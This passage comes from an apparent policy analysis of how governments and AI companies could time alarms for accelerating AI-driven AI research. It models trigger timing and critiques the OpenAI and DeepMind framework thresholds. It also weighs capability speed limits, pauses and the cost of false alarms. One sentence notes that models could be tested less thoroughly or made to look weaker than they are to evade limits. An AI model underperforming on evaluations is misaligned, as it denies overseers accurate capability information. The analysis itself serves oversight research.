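In the middle case, T is 19.0 months and the critical pace is tenfold. If the response takes six months and there is no reporting delay, the right-hand side is 0.1 + 6 ÷ 19.0, or 0.416, so the trigger has to come when progress is 2.4 times as fast as at onset. Software is then about 9 times as good as at the start, and it is about 370 times as good when the pace reaches tenfold. The trigger is therefore more than five doublings below the critical level. At the old doubling time, five doublings would take two years, so an official who used the old trend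 would see no reason to hurry.

The next table repeats the calculation for the three values of q, each with a first doubling of 4.5 months. These are new calculations.

| q | Latest trigger for a six-month response (month) | Pace at the trigger | Doublings from trigger to critical level | Latest trigger with a three-month reporting delay (month) | Pace at that trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.3× | 2.9 | before onset | none |
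| 0.76 | 11.1 | 2.4× | 5.3 | 8.1 | 1.7× |
| 0.9 | 34.5 | 4.3× | 8.0 | 31.5 | 3.3× |

No fixed pace is a good trigger for all three cases. A government that acts when progress reaches 2.4 times the old pace has exactly six months if q is 0.76. If q is 0.9, it acts about eight months earlier than necessary, and if q is 0.5, it has less than three months. It has to choose a q that represents a fast but plausible case and record it before the alarm, or officials will argue about the value when they should be acting.

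Refitting an exponential to the latest doubling still involves a choice of q, because it assumes that q is 1 from then on. In the middle case, a forecaster who waits until six months remain on the refitted trend will raise the alarm when only about four months are left.

The rule also assumes that someone can measure the current pace. With a three-month reporting delay, the trigger in the middle case must come by month 8.1. An alarm set at half a doubling above the old trend goes off in month 8.2, a few days too late, and is so sensitive that it will very likely give a false alarm within a dozen models. A time-based trigger therefore needs faster reporting or better indicators to be more reliable than this alarm.

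The rule gives a wide range of answers when applied to METR's findings. If progress at Anthropic has followed a singular curve since October 2025 and was twice as fast a year later, it will reach ten times the old pace around August 2027, and a government that needs six months to prepare would have to begin by about February 2027. If progress was already three times as fast, it is too late to begin six months ahead. If it was 1.3 times as fast, the government can wait for more than two years, and if the acceleration was a one-off step, progress never reaches tenfold. A government that waits until February could use the time to find out which case is most likely, but it should also have a response ready by then.

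OpenAI and Google DeepMind both used levels for their AI research triggers, at least in their 2025 frameworks, which they may since have revised. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a "High" level for a model that helps every researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would. Its "Critical" level is for fully automated AI research, which a company can recognise either by a superhuman AI research scientist or by a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

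The second test, which requires progress to have been five times as fast for several months, comes too late to serve as a warning. In the middle case, the pace rises from fivefold to tenfold in 1.9 months, so progress is already more than ten times as fast when the test is met. The test for a superhuman researcher and the "High" level could both come earlier, but neither includes an estimate of how much time is left.

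The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one level for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates. A second level is for AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost. The first level could trigger much earlier than OpenAI's fivefold test if "substantially" means 1.5 times, but it could also mean 5 times. The dispute over whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold shows that people can argue for a long time about wording like this.

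### Preparing the response and limiting the pace

A government can also make up the missing 2.7 months by needing less time to respond. If it completed three of the six months of drafting and negotiation before the alarm, the remaining three would fit within the 3.3 months of warning. Chan and colleagues suggest keeping emergency plans for several kinds of extreme AI progress and running war games to test them. They also suggest agreeing procedures with data centre operators for pausing particular AI research workloads, which would be much less disruptive than closing a whole centre.

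Companies could make similar preparations. Eth and Davidson want robust technical safeguards in place before a company automates its AI research, so that it doesn't start building them only after progress accelerates. But a company may abandon any advance commitment when it becomes hard to keep. If it promises to pause when progress reaches 2.4 times the old pace, it will have to decide whether to keep that promise just when its lead is growing fastest.

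Competition makes the promise harder to keep. According to The Next Web, Anthropic argues that if one company pauses alone, this only changes who is in the lead. Anthropic therefore wants leading companies in several countries to be able to slow down together and verify that the others have done so. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* quotes the company as saying that "it would be good for the world to have the option" of slowing or pausing. An option is easier to agree on than a pause, because each company can sign up before it knows whether it would be ahead. But negotiators would still have to settle the hardest terms in advance, namely the trigger and the means of verification.

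Limits on capability growth delay the critical level rather than making the response faster. Chan and colleagues include a "speed limit on capabilities growth" in the summary of their proposals, and Ord mentions limits on the increase per month as well as enforced pauses at particular levels. Suppose that in the middle case, once progress reaches twice the old pace, a limit holds it there. A further 32-fold increase in capability then takes almost six months longer than it would without the limit, and a 1,024-fold increase takes almost 17 months longer.

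Those gains are much larger than faster reporting could give, but they depend on a limit that regulators can enforce. A limit of 15 points a year on Anthropic's capability index, roughly the index's old rate of growth, would allow 3.75 points a quarter. Two versions of what may be the same model have differed by about 1.6 points, more than 40% of that quarterly allowance. Regulators could reduce the error by measuring growth over a year, but a company could then use most of its annual allowance in a few weeks. A company might also test its models less thoroughly or make them look weaker than they are.

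Capability also increases in steps, and a company may not know how large the next step is until it has trained the model. If regulators limited capability, they would therefore sometimes discover a violation only after the more capable system exists. They could instead limit research inputs, such as the computing power available to automated researchers. These inputs are easier to measure in advance, but more efficient software would gradually loosen the limit unless regulators kept tightening it.

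Governments might also misuse the power. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow every company except one it favours. Independent auditors and a trigger written into law would make this harder, but they would also make the rule harder to correct if the trigger turned out to be wrong.

### The cost of acting early

All of these measures make false alarms more likely or more harmful. A pause delays AI's benefits, including medical research, and may let a less careful competitor take the lead. Chan, Padarath and colleagues also worry that rapid progress could push governments into hasty restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce. Officials who have already acted on false alarms will probably be slower to act on the next warning.

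Whether to act on an uncertain alarm depends on how much harm the response would prevent if the alarm is real and how much it would cause if the alarm is false. In the earlier example with a 10% prior chance of acceleration, an alarm is correct 23% of the time, so acting on it is worthwhile on average if the harm prevented would be more than 3.3 times the harm caused. If the response is a six-week pause, the company loses about 20 weeks to false alarms for every real one. That loss seems acceptable if the danger is losing control of AI systems, but only if six weeks is long enough to make a difference.

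There is also a good case for waiting, because the curvature in a trend becomes clearer quickly as data accumulate. If models keep coming out at the same rate, extending a 12-month window by three months reduces the standard error of the curvature by about 43%. The extra data might show that the acceleration was a one-off step, as the one in 2024 seems to have been, and prevent a serious mistake.

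How long a government can safely wait depends on q, which it is still trying to learn. If a response takes six months and there is no reporting delay, the alarm at one doubling above the old trend leaves almost 17 months to spare when q is 0.9, so waiting for better evidence would be sensible. When q is 0.76, it leaves about nine days. An evaluator usually can't tell these two values apart at the time of the alarm, so the government usually won't know whether it is safe to wait.

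The best compromise is to require stronger evidence for steps that would do more harm if the alarm were false. A weak alarm could justify moving companies from quarterly to monthly reporting, sending in auditors and starting the legal work for a pause, since these steps do little harm if the alarm is false. The pause itself could require confirmation from a second indicator. If the preparation takes three of the response's six months, officials can spend those three months collecting evidence without delaying the pause.
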